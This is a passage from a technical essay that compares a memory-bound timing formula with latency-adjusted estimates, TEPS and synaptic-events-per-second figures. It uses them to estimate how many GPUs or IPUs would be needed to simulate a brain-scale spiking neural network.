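The formula is usually off by a factor of two to five for language models, but it is much further off for the cortical microcircuit. On an RTX 4090, it predicts that each simulated second takes 0.007 seconds to compute, all of it spent reading from memory. The simulation took 0.27 seconds, about 40 times as long. On four IPUs, the formula is off by a factor of about 800.

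Most of the difference comes from latency, which the formula leaves out. It needs a fourth time:

number of steps that must follow one another × minimum delay per step

If GeNN's starting delay of about 10 microseconds per step also applies to the RTX 4090, the delays over the microcircuit's 10,000 steps add up to about 0.1 seconds. Including them reduces the error to less than threefold. Only someone who already knows how the program divides its work can use this added term, and the other three terms cannot replace it.

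### TEPS and synaptic events per second

Both TEPS and synaptic events per second are measured speeds, so they include latency and scattered memory access without any formula. In the record Graph500 run, each H100 reached 50 billion TEPS. At that rate, 2,000 H100s would match the brain's 10^14 synaptic events per second. NVIDIA's Eos reached 12 billion TEPS per chip, which would raise the number to about 8,300. If the record program skipped 90 percent of the edges, 20,000 would be a fairer figure. TEPS comes closer than FLOP/s to the other estimates for the event-driven network, but the estimated number of chips varies tenfold with the software and the way of counting.

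Synaptic events per second suits brain simulation better because it doesn't count skipped edges, but it also varies with the network and the program. At the RTX 4090's speed, matching the brain would take 29,000 chips. At the speed Lu and colleagues reached in their simulation of a whole human brain, it would take 120,000 to 270,000 of their older GPUs, depending on the firing rate. Their figure is probably the better guide because it includes the time spent sending spikes among thousands of GPUs, though newer chips would lower the number.

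A speed measured on a small network can also be misleading because it doesn't reflect how many synapses the machine can store. At the rate each IPU achieved on the microcircuit, about 18,500 IPUs could handle the brain's synaptic events, but they could store only about 2 percent of its synapses. Researchers can avoid this error by measuring speed on a network that fills the machine's memory and reporting the number of synapses. Even then, the measure doesn't apply to the shared version or to ordinary language models, which have no spikes to count.
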